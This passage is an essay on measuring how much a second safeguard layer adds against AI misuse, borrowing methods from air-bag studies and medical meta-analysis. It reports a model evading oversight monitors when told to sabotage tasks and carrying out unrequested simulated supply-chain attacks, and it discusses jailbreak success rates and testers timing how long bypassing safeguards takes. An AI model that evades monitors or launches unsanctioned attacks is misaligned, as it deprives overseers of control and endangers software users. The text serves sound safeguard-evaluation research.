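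The two layers may also have changed in opposite directions, with the model behaving better and the monitor catching a smaller share of its misbehavior. Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before acting, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to sabotage a task. This makes a fall in flags harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 200 tasks and a monitor flags 160 of them, or 80%. If Astra gets 80 flags, it may have misbehaved in 100 tasks if the monitor still catches 80%, or in 200 tasks if it now catches only 40%. The second possibility is extreme, but it can't be ruled out from the flags alone. The evidence against it is that OpenAI saw the evasion mainly when it instructed the model to evade, and that its other tests also found Astra better behaved.

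Tests also change between models. OpenAI (2026) records in the change log of Astra's system card that it updated some alignment evaluations within three weeks of release and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, a difference in scores between Astra and a later model could be partly due to the change in tests.

### What one arm of a test leaves open

In September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks compromise software that other people will install. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

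UK AISI said after similar tests in July that it disables these classifiers to find out what a model can do, and that the public doesn't get models in this form. The 29.2% is therefore a primary-only rate, with the model's training as the primary safeguard. If the classifiers only block, the rate with them on could be anywhere from 0% to 29.2%. They might work well because attack code looks much the same whoever wanted it, or poorly because the user's request was innocent. The 23-point gap between Astra and Sol isn't evidence either way, since the classifiers were off for both.

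A second arm with the classifiers on would show whether they add protection in these simulations. Because the baseline rate is so high, about 120 independent runs per arm would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

### What air bags add for drivers who wear seat belts

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had to estimate the value of an added safeguard without a randomised trial. By the 1990s it knew that seat belts prevented many deaths, and it wanted to know how many additional deaths air bags prevented. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1999) warns against simply comparing death rates in cars with and without air bags, because manufacturers first installed air bags in sporty cars and in larger, more expensive ones. People drive these cars differently and have different kinds of crashes in them.

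NHTSA's first method compared drivers with front passengers in cars that had an air bag only for the driver. Analysts divided the number of driver deaths in these cars by the number of front-passenger deaths, then compared this ratio with the one for earlier cars of the same models, which had only seat belts. Reckless driving or a severe crash endangers both people, so its effect largely cancels out. The second method compared driver deaths in frontal crashes with driver deaths in other crashes, on the assumption that air bags make no difference in the others. The results were fairly close, with air bags reducing driver deaths by 10% across all crashes under the first method and by 13% under the second.

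NHTSA then separated drivers by belt use. In purely frontal crashes, air bags reduced deaths by 21% among belted drivers and 34% among unbelted ones. Across all crashes, NHTSA estimated reductions of about 9% and 14%. Belts alone reduced deaths by 45%. So out of 100 drivers who would die with no protection, 55 would still die with only a belt, and adding an air bag would save 9% of those 55, or about 5 drivers.

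| Drivers who would die, out of 100 | |
|---|---|
| Sum of the separate reductions | 41 |
| Product of the separate risk ratios | 47 |
| NHTSA's estimate for belt and air bag | 50 |
| Belt alone | 55 |

Of 100 drivers who would die with neither a belt nor an air bag, an air bag saves 14 if they are unbelted, but only 5 if they wear belts. The belt and air bag together save 3 fewer lives than they would if the air bag cut deaths by the same percentage with and without belts. This shortfall could be due to chance. In frontal crashes, the reductions for belted and unbelted drivers both differ significantly from zero, but that doesn't establish that they differ from each other.

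Glassbrenner and Starnes (2009), in *Lives Saved Calculations for Seat Belts and Frontal Air Bags*, call the effect on belted drivers the "residual effectiveness" of air bags. It is the share of people who would die with a belt alone but would survive with an air bag as well. Added protection similarly depends on the share of the primary safeguard's misses that the second layer stops. Their later figures are 48% for a driver's belt in a car, 14% for an air bag without a belt and 11% for an air bag with one. The joint reduction is 48% + 11% × 52%, or 53.7%, which is even closer to the 55.3% that the product predicts. Like the earlier 50%, this figure is calculated from separate estimates. NHTSA did not directly compare drivers who had both protections with drivers who had neither.

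The data had other weaknesses. Survivors often claimed to have worn a belt when they hadn't, which makes belts look more effective than they are. For serious injuries, NHTSA found no added protection from air bags: belts alone reduced the risk by 67%, and belts with an air bag reduced it by 64%. But these estimates were unstable. The estimate for air bags alone had risen to 42% from 7% in the previous report, where it was based on only 92 serious injuries. The added layer also did harm, even though it protected adults on average: by September 1998, NHTSA had confirmed that passenger air bags had killed 66 infants and children.

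A developer could adapt the front-passenger method to a layer that covers only some topics. Suppose a new classifier screens for chemical weapons, and the developer updates the model in the same week. Harmful answers fall from 60 to 30 a month on chemical weapons, and from 40 to 30 on hacking, which the classifier doesn't cover. The ratio of chemical weapons answers to hacking answers falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the developer would estimate that the classifier reduced harmful answers on chemical weapons by a third, instead of the half that a before-and-after comparison suggests. This works only if the update affects both topics equally and attackers don't switch from one to the other. Kahane reports that belts and frontal air bags remained about as effective in NHTSA's follow-up studies, but the developer would need to repeat the measurement because attackers may learn to get around the classifier.

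### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do real laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

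Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on success runs from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Other results favoured AI. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect. Today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, so these results may no longer hold.

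The trial compares having AI with not having it. It doesn't test safeguards, because the models' safety classifiers were off for everyone in the AI group. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect of AI, so the similarity between 5.2% and 6.6% doesn't mean that safeguards are unnecessary. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

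### The arms and numbers that a safeguard trial needs

A trial of an added safeguard needs at least two groups, one using AI with the primary safeguard and one using AI with both. Two more make the result much easier to interpret:

| Arm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Internet only | What people achieve without AI |
| AI with neither safeguard | How much unprotected AI helps them |
| AI with the primary safeguard | The primary-only rate |
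| AI with both safeguards | What remains after adding the layer |

If 5% succeed with the internet alone and 6% with the primary safeguard in place, the added layer can be expected to remove only about 1 point, however many answers it blocks. The unprotected arm helps to explain a result of no difference. The added layer may have failed, or the AI may not have been helping anyone in the first place. (A fifth arm, with the added layer alone, would complete the two-by-two design.)

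Participants also need a reason to evade the safeguards and time to practise, or the trial will measure only how novices react to a first refusal. For safety, they have to work on harmless stand-in tasks, which a classifier built to stop weapons work would probably allow. Researchers would have to retune the classifier to treat the stand-in as forbidden, then check that it blocks those requests about as reliably as real weapons requests. They would also need to keep participants from using AI they weren't assigned. In the novice trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, although leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

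The hardest requirement is the number of people. Let p1 and p2 be the success rates in two arms with n people each. The standard error of the difference is the square root of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so in 80% of trials. Solving for n gives

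n = 2.8² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Detecting a fall from 6% to 3% would take 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0291) / 0.0009, or about 750 people per arm. A two-arm trial would need 1,500 people, nearly ten times as many as the novice trial, and a four-arm trial would need 3,000. If everyone attended 39 four-hour sessions, the two-arm trial would take 234,000 hours of laboratory work. With 77 people per arm, researchers would expect about five successes in one arm and two in the other, a difference that often occurs by chance.

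A trial needs fewer participants if it measures an outcome that more people reach. Detecting a fall from 68.8% to 55.3%, the two success rates for growing cells, would take about 200 participants per arm. But growing cells is a long way from causing harm, so a safeguard could hinder that step without preventing much harm. Researchers can also measure how long people take. In the novice trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

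### From bypass effort to harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers at UK AISI, also uses time to link safeguards to harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its safeguards keep novices from using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

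Experts first write a set of requests that represent one route to that harm. Testers try to get them answered, and the developer plots how many each tester has had answered against the time spent evading safeguards. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

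The developer then combines this bypass effort with estimates of how a novice's chance of success rises with time spent on the project and how long novices are willing to keep trying. In a simplified example, everyone who puts in the required time succeeds. The project takes 12 months without AI and 6 with an unprotected AI. Evading the primary safeguard adds 1 month, and evading both safeguards adds 4.

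| System | Months needed | People willing to spend that long |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 25 |
| Unprotected AI | 6 | 100 |
| AI with the primary safeguard | 7 | 80 |
| AI with both safeguards | 10 | 40 |

The added safeguard halves the number of people who succeed, from 80 to 40. Since 25 would succeed without AI, the number who succeed because of AI falls from 55 to 15. Making the safeguards harder to bypass helps only until working without AI becomes faster. If evading both safeguards took 8 months, the project would take 14 months with AI, so people would do it without AI and 25 would still succeed. The extra 3 months would also prevent very little if nearly all attackers were willing to spend two years.

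Much of this rests on experts' judgement, since nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist. The effort needed to evade both safeguards might also suddenly fall to minutes if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on any request, and in the example the number of successes would then return to nearly 100. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after launch, search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and pay people who report them. The developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, and has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches the limit. The month stands in for however long a real developer would need to notice and fix a problem.

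## Combining studies whose baseline risk differs

Few studies of layered safeguards record enough successful attacks to be conclusive on their own. Medical researchers with the same problem pool the results of many trials, which is called meta-analysis. Pooling is difficult because baseline risk, the rate of harm in a study's comparison arm, varies greatly between studies and affects how large the same benefit looks.

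### One layer at two baselines

Suppose an added layer stops half of the attacks that get past the primary safeguard. If 40% of attacks get past the primary safeguard, the layer prevents 20 successes per 100 attempts, but if only 2% do, it prevents 1. Two teams could test this layer on different systems and report 20 percentage points of added protection and 1 percentage point, even though it stops half of the remaining attacks on both.

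The team with the low baseline would also need a much larger test. With separate attempts in each arm, the previous section's formula gives about 80 attempts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 40% to 20%, and about 2,300 for the fall from 2% to 1%. When the baseline is low, detecting a halving takes roughly 47 successes in the primary-only arm, so a baseline of 0.1% requires about 47,000 attempts per arm.

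*Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts every patient's risk by 25%. Across the whole trial, risk falls from 8% to 6%, so doctors have to treat 50 patients to prevent one bad outcome. That average doesn't fit either high-risk patients, for whom the number is 20, or typical patients, for whom it is 100.

### Floor effects on a model that refuses readily

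In the seven-layer study, the guard classifier faced the same automated search on two models:

| | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended rate | 74% | 15% |
| Rate with the guard | 3% | 1.3% |
| Reduction in points | 71 | 13 |
| Risk ratio | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Odds ratio | 0.011 | 0.079 |

The guard blocked 96% of the search's prompts on both models, but it could lower the risk on Llama 2 by at most 15 percentage points because Llama 2 had already refused most of the requests.

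On Llama 2, only four of 300 attempts succeeded with the guard alone, so the other six layers had almost nothing left to stop. The full stack stopped all four, the best possible result, but a drop from four successes to none gives a p-value of 0.125 on McNemar's test. The experiment therefore could not have shown that the other six layers added protection on this model, however effective they were.

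The low baseline also made correlations unstable. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the correlation between separate attacks on the undefended model as a benchmark for judging pairs of layers. On Llama 2, two runs gave a benchmark of 0.50, and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna. A third run lowered the benchmark to 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it. Before starting such a study, they advise two quick checks, which are attacking the undefended model and sending it harmless prompts. If the attack hardly ever succeeds, or the model refuses nearly everything, the full experiment will show very little.

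### Why baselines differ

Even for one model, the baseline risk depends on how hard the attacker tries. Undefended Vicuna gave harmful answers to 7% of the study's requests with plain wording, 32% with a stock suffix, and 74% after the automated search. A layer tested only on the plain requests could lower the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

The set of cases also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests mentioned in the first section, on which Vicuna had a 52% attack success rate without any attack technique. Some of them, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, did not violate any company's rules under any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

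Harmless prompts in a test set raise the baseline and make the measured benefit of a safeguard understate its real effect. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts are harmless, the model answers all of them, and the judge counts each answer as a success. An added layer halves the success rate on the other 70, from 20% to 10%. The measured rate for the whole set falls from 44% to 37%, a relative reduction of only 16% instead of 50%.

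The choice of judge also changes the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on Claude Haiku with a success rate of 24% when scored by a rule-based judge and 64% when scored by a ChatGPT model.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, evaluators have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and what attackers know and can spend. Two rates are comparable under two conditions.

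One condition is conceptual coherence, meaning that comparing the underlying probabilities would make sense even if evaluators knew them exactly. Comparing the chance of success in one try with the chance of at least one success in 392 tries fails this condition. The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that the test measures those probabilities accurately. In one illustration, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

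Larger samples solve neither problem, since they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Comparing the two arms of a single study avoids some of the difficulty, because both arms can use the same goals, attacker and judge. A meta-analysis should therefore pool the effect found within each study rather than compare one study's primary-only rate with another study's rate with both safeguards.

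### What repeated tries do to a comparison

Suppose each try succeeds 5% of the time against the primary safeguard and 1% of the time against both safeguards. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success changes as follows:

| Tries | Primary alone | Both | Difference in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 54 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
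| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 1 | 0.99 | near 0 |

The safeguards are the same in every row. As tries accumulate, the added layer looks steadily less useful by the risk ratio and steadily more useful by the odds ratio, while the difference in percentage points rises and then falls. Only the effort an attacker needs stays the same. An even chance of success takes 14 tries against the primary safeguard alone and 69 against both, about five times as many. Studies that allow different numbers of tries would be easier to combine if they reported how many tries an attacker needs for an even chance of success.

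Real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, given in the first section, attacks without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 86% after only ten. A rate of 78.6% after 200 independent attempts would imply a success rate of 0.8% per attempt, less than a twentieth of the measured rate. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others.

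The average success rate for a single try is a poor guide to how often persistent attackers succeed. If every case has an independent 5% chance of success on each try, attackers succeed in about 99% of cases within 100 tries. If they always succeed in 5% of cases and never in the rest, the success rate is 5% after one try and still 5% after 100.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they sampled 49 answers per prompt from Llama 2 at each of many settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% at most settings. But as they made the answers more random, more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose. Two studies with the same single-try baseline could therefore have very different baselines after 49 tries, and the 49-try baseline can't be calculated from the single-try baseline without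 results for each prompt.

### Which measure to carry between studies

To apply a result to a system with a different baseline, an analyst has to assume that something about the layer's effect stays constant. Suppose one study finds that a layer lowers attack success from 40% to 20%. The three usual measures lead to different predictions elsewhere:

| What stays constant | Rate with the layer if the baseline is 2% | If the baseline is 80% |
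|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (20 points) | −18%, which is impossible | 60% |
| Risk ratio (0.5) | 1% | 40% |
| Odds ratio (0.375) | 0.8% | 60% |

Deeks (2002) compared these measures across published systematic reviews of medical trials and found that risk ratios and odds ratios were, on average, more consistent from trial to trial than risk differences. Reviewers still have to choose between the two ratios. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical trials, lists the choice of measure among the decisions to check in a sensitivity analysis, according to *A new measure of treatment effect for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018).

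Critics of the odds ratio object mainly that people mistake it for a risk ratio. In the example, someone who did so would think the layer stops 62.5% of otherwise successful attacks, when it stops 50%. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, checked 193 medical trials with yes-or-no primary outcomes. Researchers had reported an odds ratio in 24 of them, and in five of those 24 it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

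The odds ratio does have mathematical advantages. According to *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis*, analysts who use risk ratios have to add restrictions to keep the estimated risks below 100%. Unlike the odds ratio, the risk ratio also gives different predictions depending on whether analysts count attacks stopped or attacks that succeed. In the example, the layer raises the share of attacks stopped from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 1.33. For a system that already stops 98% of attacks, that ratio predicts that adding the layer would raise the share to 131%.

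If the odds ratio is constant, a layer prevents the most harm when baseline risk is moderate. With an odds ratio of 0.375, the layer reduces risk by up to about 24 percentage points, at a baseline of 62%, and the reduction shrinks towards zero as the baseline approaches 0% or 100%. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, proposed a similar curve for drugs, in which moderate-risk patients gain the most, but they offered it as a hypothesis to test.

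For a safeguard that only blocks, the risk ratio is the better starting point because it directly gives the share of the primary safeguard's misses that the added layer also misses. A developer can multiply the pooled share by their own system's primary-only rate to estimate the rate with both layers. The guard's results on Vicuna and Llama 2 also fit a constant risk ratio better than a constant odds ratio, though two models are far too few to be conclusive.

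Even so, the share may change with the reason for the low baseline. If the baseline is low because attackers are less persistent, the added layer may stop the same fraction of their attacks, but if it is low because the primary safeguard is stronger, the remaining attacks are probably harder to stop. In the earlier example with hard and easy cases, an extra layer missed 83% of what got past one layer and 91% of what got past two. Using the 83% for the stronger stack would predict that the extra layer stops 17% of what remains, almost twice the actual 9%.

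### Pooling effects that vary

The simplest way to combine studies is to add up their attempts and successes, but this can make a layer that does nothing look effective. Suppose a layer has no effect on either of two models. Attacks succeed 40% of the time on the weaker model and 2% of the time on the stronger one, with or without the layer. Researchers make 900 attempts on the weaker model without the layer and 100 with it, then 100 attempts on the stronger model without the layer and 900 with it. Across both models, 362 of 1,000 attempts succeed without the layer and 58 of 1,000 succeed with it. The layer appears to reduce successful attacks by 84%, because most of the attempts that included it were on the stronger model. This could realistically happen if developers put the newest layers on the newest models.

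Analysts can avoid the error by calculating the effect separately in each study and then averaging the effects. *Numbers needed to treat derived from meta-analyses* explains that in a fixed-effect meta-analysis, analysts assume that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. In a random-effects analysis, they assume that the true effects vary and that the studies are a sample from a wider population of effects. The random-effects assumption is much more plausible for safeguards tested on different models by different attackers.

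In both methods, precise studies count for more. A random-effects analysis gives each study the weight

1 / (the study's sampling variance + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio. Suppose a large study finds a risk ratio of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale, and a small one finds 0.25 with a standard error of 0.4. With τ² at zero, the large study gets 16 times the weight of the small one and the pooled risk ratio is 0.48. If τ is 0.3, it gets only 2.5 times the weight and the pooled ratio is 0.41. A very precise result from one system is still a result from one system.

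A developer considering the layer needs to know how much its effect varies between systems, as well as its average effect. If the average risk ratio is 0.5 and τ is 0.3, about 95% of systems will have a true risk ratio between 0.28 and 0.90. Across those systems, the layer stops between a tenth and nearly three quarters of the remaining attacks.

### The false slope

Plotting each study's benefit against its observed baseline is an unreliable way to test whether baseline risk explains some of this variation, because the plot can show a slope even when all the studies are identical.

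Suppose many teams test the same layer on the same system, with 100 separate attempts in each arm. The true success rates are 10% with the primary safeguard alone and 5% with both. By chance, some teams record a primary-only rate of 13% and others 7%. Chance variation in one arm doesn't affect the other, so both groups still average about 5% with the layer on. The first group reports an average benefit of about 8 percentage points, and the second about 2. Plotting benefit against the primary-only rate makes the layer seem to work best where that rate is high, even though every team tested the same system.

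The slope appears because the observed baseline is on both axes. The benefit is the baseline minus the rate with both safeguards, so an error in the baseline that moves a study 3 points to the right also moves it 3 points up. Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned in *The Relation between Treatment Benefit and Underlying Risk in Meta-Analysis* (1996) that such analyses can lead to seriously flawed conclusions, and that the usual alternative plots are also biased in most circumstances.

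One of those alternatives plots the rate with both safeguards against the baseline, which keeps the baseline off the vertical axis. Chance errors in the baseline still flatten the line, however:

fitted slope = true slope × variance of true baselines / (variance of true baselines + error variance)

If a layer halves attack success everywhere, the true slope of the rate with both safeguards against the baseline rate is 0.5. If true baselines vary between studies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and chance adds errors of the same size to the measured baselines, the fitted slope is only 0.25. The rate with both safeguards then seems to rise too slowly with the baseline, which again makes the layer look better than it is on vulnerable systems and worse than it is on strong ones.

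A better method treats each study's true baseline as unknown. The analyst assumes that the true baselines follow some distribution, states how precisely each study measured its own, and estimates the relationship between the true rates. This method treats an extreme baseline from 100 attempts as partly luck, but barely adjusts the same baseline from 10,000 attempts. Arends and colleagues (2000) used it to reanalyse three medical meta-analyses. Sharp and Thompson's model can also estimate the baseline at which a treatment turns from helpful to harmful, which could be useful for safeguards that rewrite prompts.

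*Measurement errors in control risk regression* (Guolo, 2021) compared several corrections on simulated data. One that worked acceptably in every scenario adds more random error to the baselines, records how the slope changes as the error grows, and extends that trend back to zero error. Guolo also notes that errors in the two arms of a study may be related. They are certain to be related when evaluators run the same attempts with and without a layer, so evaluators need to report the paired results as well as the two rates.

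Corrected regressions still need suitable data. *Incorporating adjustments for variability in control group response rates in network meta-analysis* suggests that adjusting for baseline is most useful when there are more than about five studies of the same comparison, their baselines vary widely, and there is a real relationship between baseline and effect. An apparent relationship may also have another cause. If the studies with high baselines all used older models, the regression can't separate the effect of the baseline from that of model age.

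Sharp, Thompson and Altman preferred to study measured patient characteristics instead of baseline risk. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* explains that medical researchers often use baseline risk as a proxy for the patients' condition, which is difficult to measure. Evaluators of safeguards have less need for a proxy because they choose the model, the attacker and the number of tries, and can include these directly in the analysis.

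### Testing additivity across studies

Very few studies test every combination of their layers. Component network meta-analysis can fill some of the gaps by combining studies that share layers. Its simplest form assumes that each layer adds a fixed amount to the log odds ratio or log risk ratio, whatever other layers are present. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so "additive" here corresponds to the log-odds or product rule from the second section, not to adding percentage points.

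If safeguard effects are additive on the log scale, anything both arms share cancels out. Suppose one study finds that a classifier alone has a risk ratio of 0.25, and another finds that adding it to refusal training has a risk ratio of 0.5. Under additivity, both studies estimate the same number. If each log risk ratio has a standard error of 0.2, the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), and additivity looks doubtful. With standard errors of 0.4, the same gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Even a clear gap could be due to the studies using different models or attackers, which is why the random-effects version allows for variation between studies.

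Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer (2019), in *Network meta‐analysis of multicomponent interventions*, extend this check to a whole network. They fit one model with a separate effect for every combination of treatments and another in which each combination's effect is the sum of its parts' effects, then test whether the additive model fits significantly worse. Their example covers 93 trials of treatments for depression, including three combinations of a drug with a psychological therapy. The additive model fitted somewhat worse, but not significantly (p = 0.083), and they concluded that the additivity assumption seemed justified.

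That conclusion is generous, because only three combinations could reveal a departure from additivity, and the data for one of them came from a single trial of 34 patients. That trial implied an odds ratio of 31 for recovery compared with placebo, which the additive model reduced to a more believable 3.9. For another combination, the model raised the odds ratio from 1.5 to 2.3 and made it statistically significant, although patients who received both treatments in the only trial had not done significantly better than those who received just the drug or just the therapy. Borrowing results from other studies can correct a fluke, but it can also produce an estimated benefit that no trial of the combination has observed.

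If additivity fails, analysts can add an interaction term for a particular pair of components. Rücker and colleagues advise choosing these pairs in advance, so that analysts don't keep testing pairs until they find an interaction. *Model selection for component network meta-analysis in connected and disconnected networks* (Petropoulou, Rücker and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to evaluate a procedure that starts with the additive model and adds interaction terms step by step. The protocol for *Psychosocial interventions for military personnel with PTSD* plans a more intuitive check, which tests whether a component has the same effect in studies where both arms share another component as in studies where they don't.

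The method can link groups of studies that have no system in common, provided that their stacks share some layers. This would be useful for AI safeguards, because research teams often test quite different stacks. But the analysis would have to assume that the layers' effects add up. Rücker and colleagues point out that this assumption can't be tested when the groups share no system, because there is no fuller model to compare the additive model with.

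### What a pooled analysis of AI safeguards would need

Alotaibi and Ahmed review earlier work, including new ways to combine safeguards, attacks on whole pipelines and broad comparisons of defences, but they describe no meta-analysis of how much protection a second layer adds. They did not search the literature systematically, so one may exist. Luo and Han's test of many combinations has some of what such a meta-analysis would need, but it is a single study in which every defence faced the same few attacks.

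To be usable in a pooled analysis, a study would have to report:

- the number of attempts and successes in each arm, including the undefended system and the added layer alone if the analysis is to test additivity
- how many attempts succeeded only with the layer and only without it, if both arms used the same attempts
- which safeguards were running in the comparison arm, and the exact model version and settings
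- the harmful requests, and how the researchers checked that answering them would do harm
- what the attacker knew, how much effort each arm received, and whether the attacker adapted to the added layer
- success rates at several numbers of tries, with the number of distinct requests
- the judge's rates of missed and false successes, separately for each arm

Publishing the result of every attempt would supply much of this information and let others recalculate the rates for a different number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that mismatched comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards without such records. They had to run new experiments because the existing data weren't sufficient.
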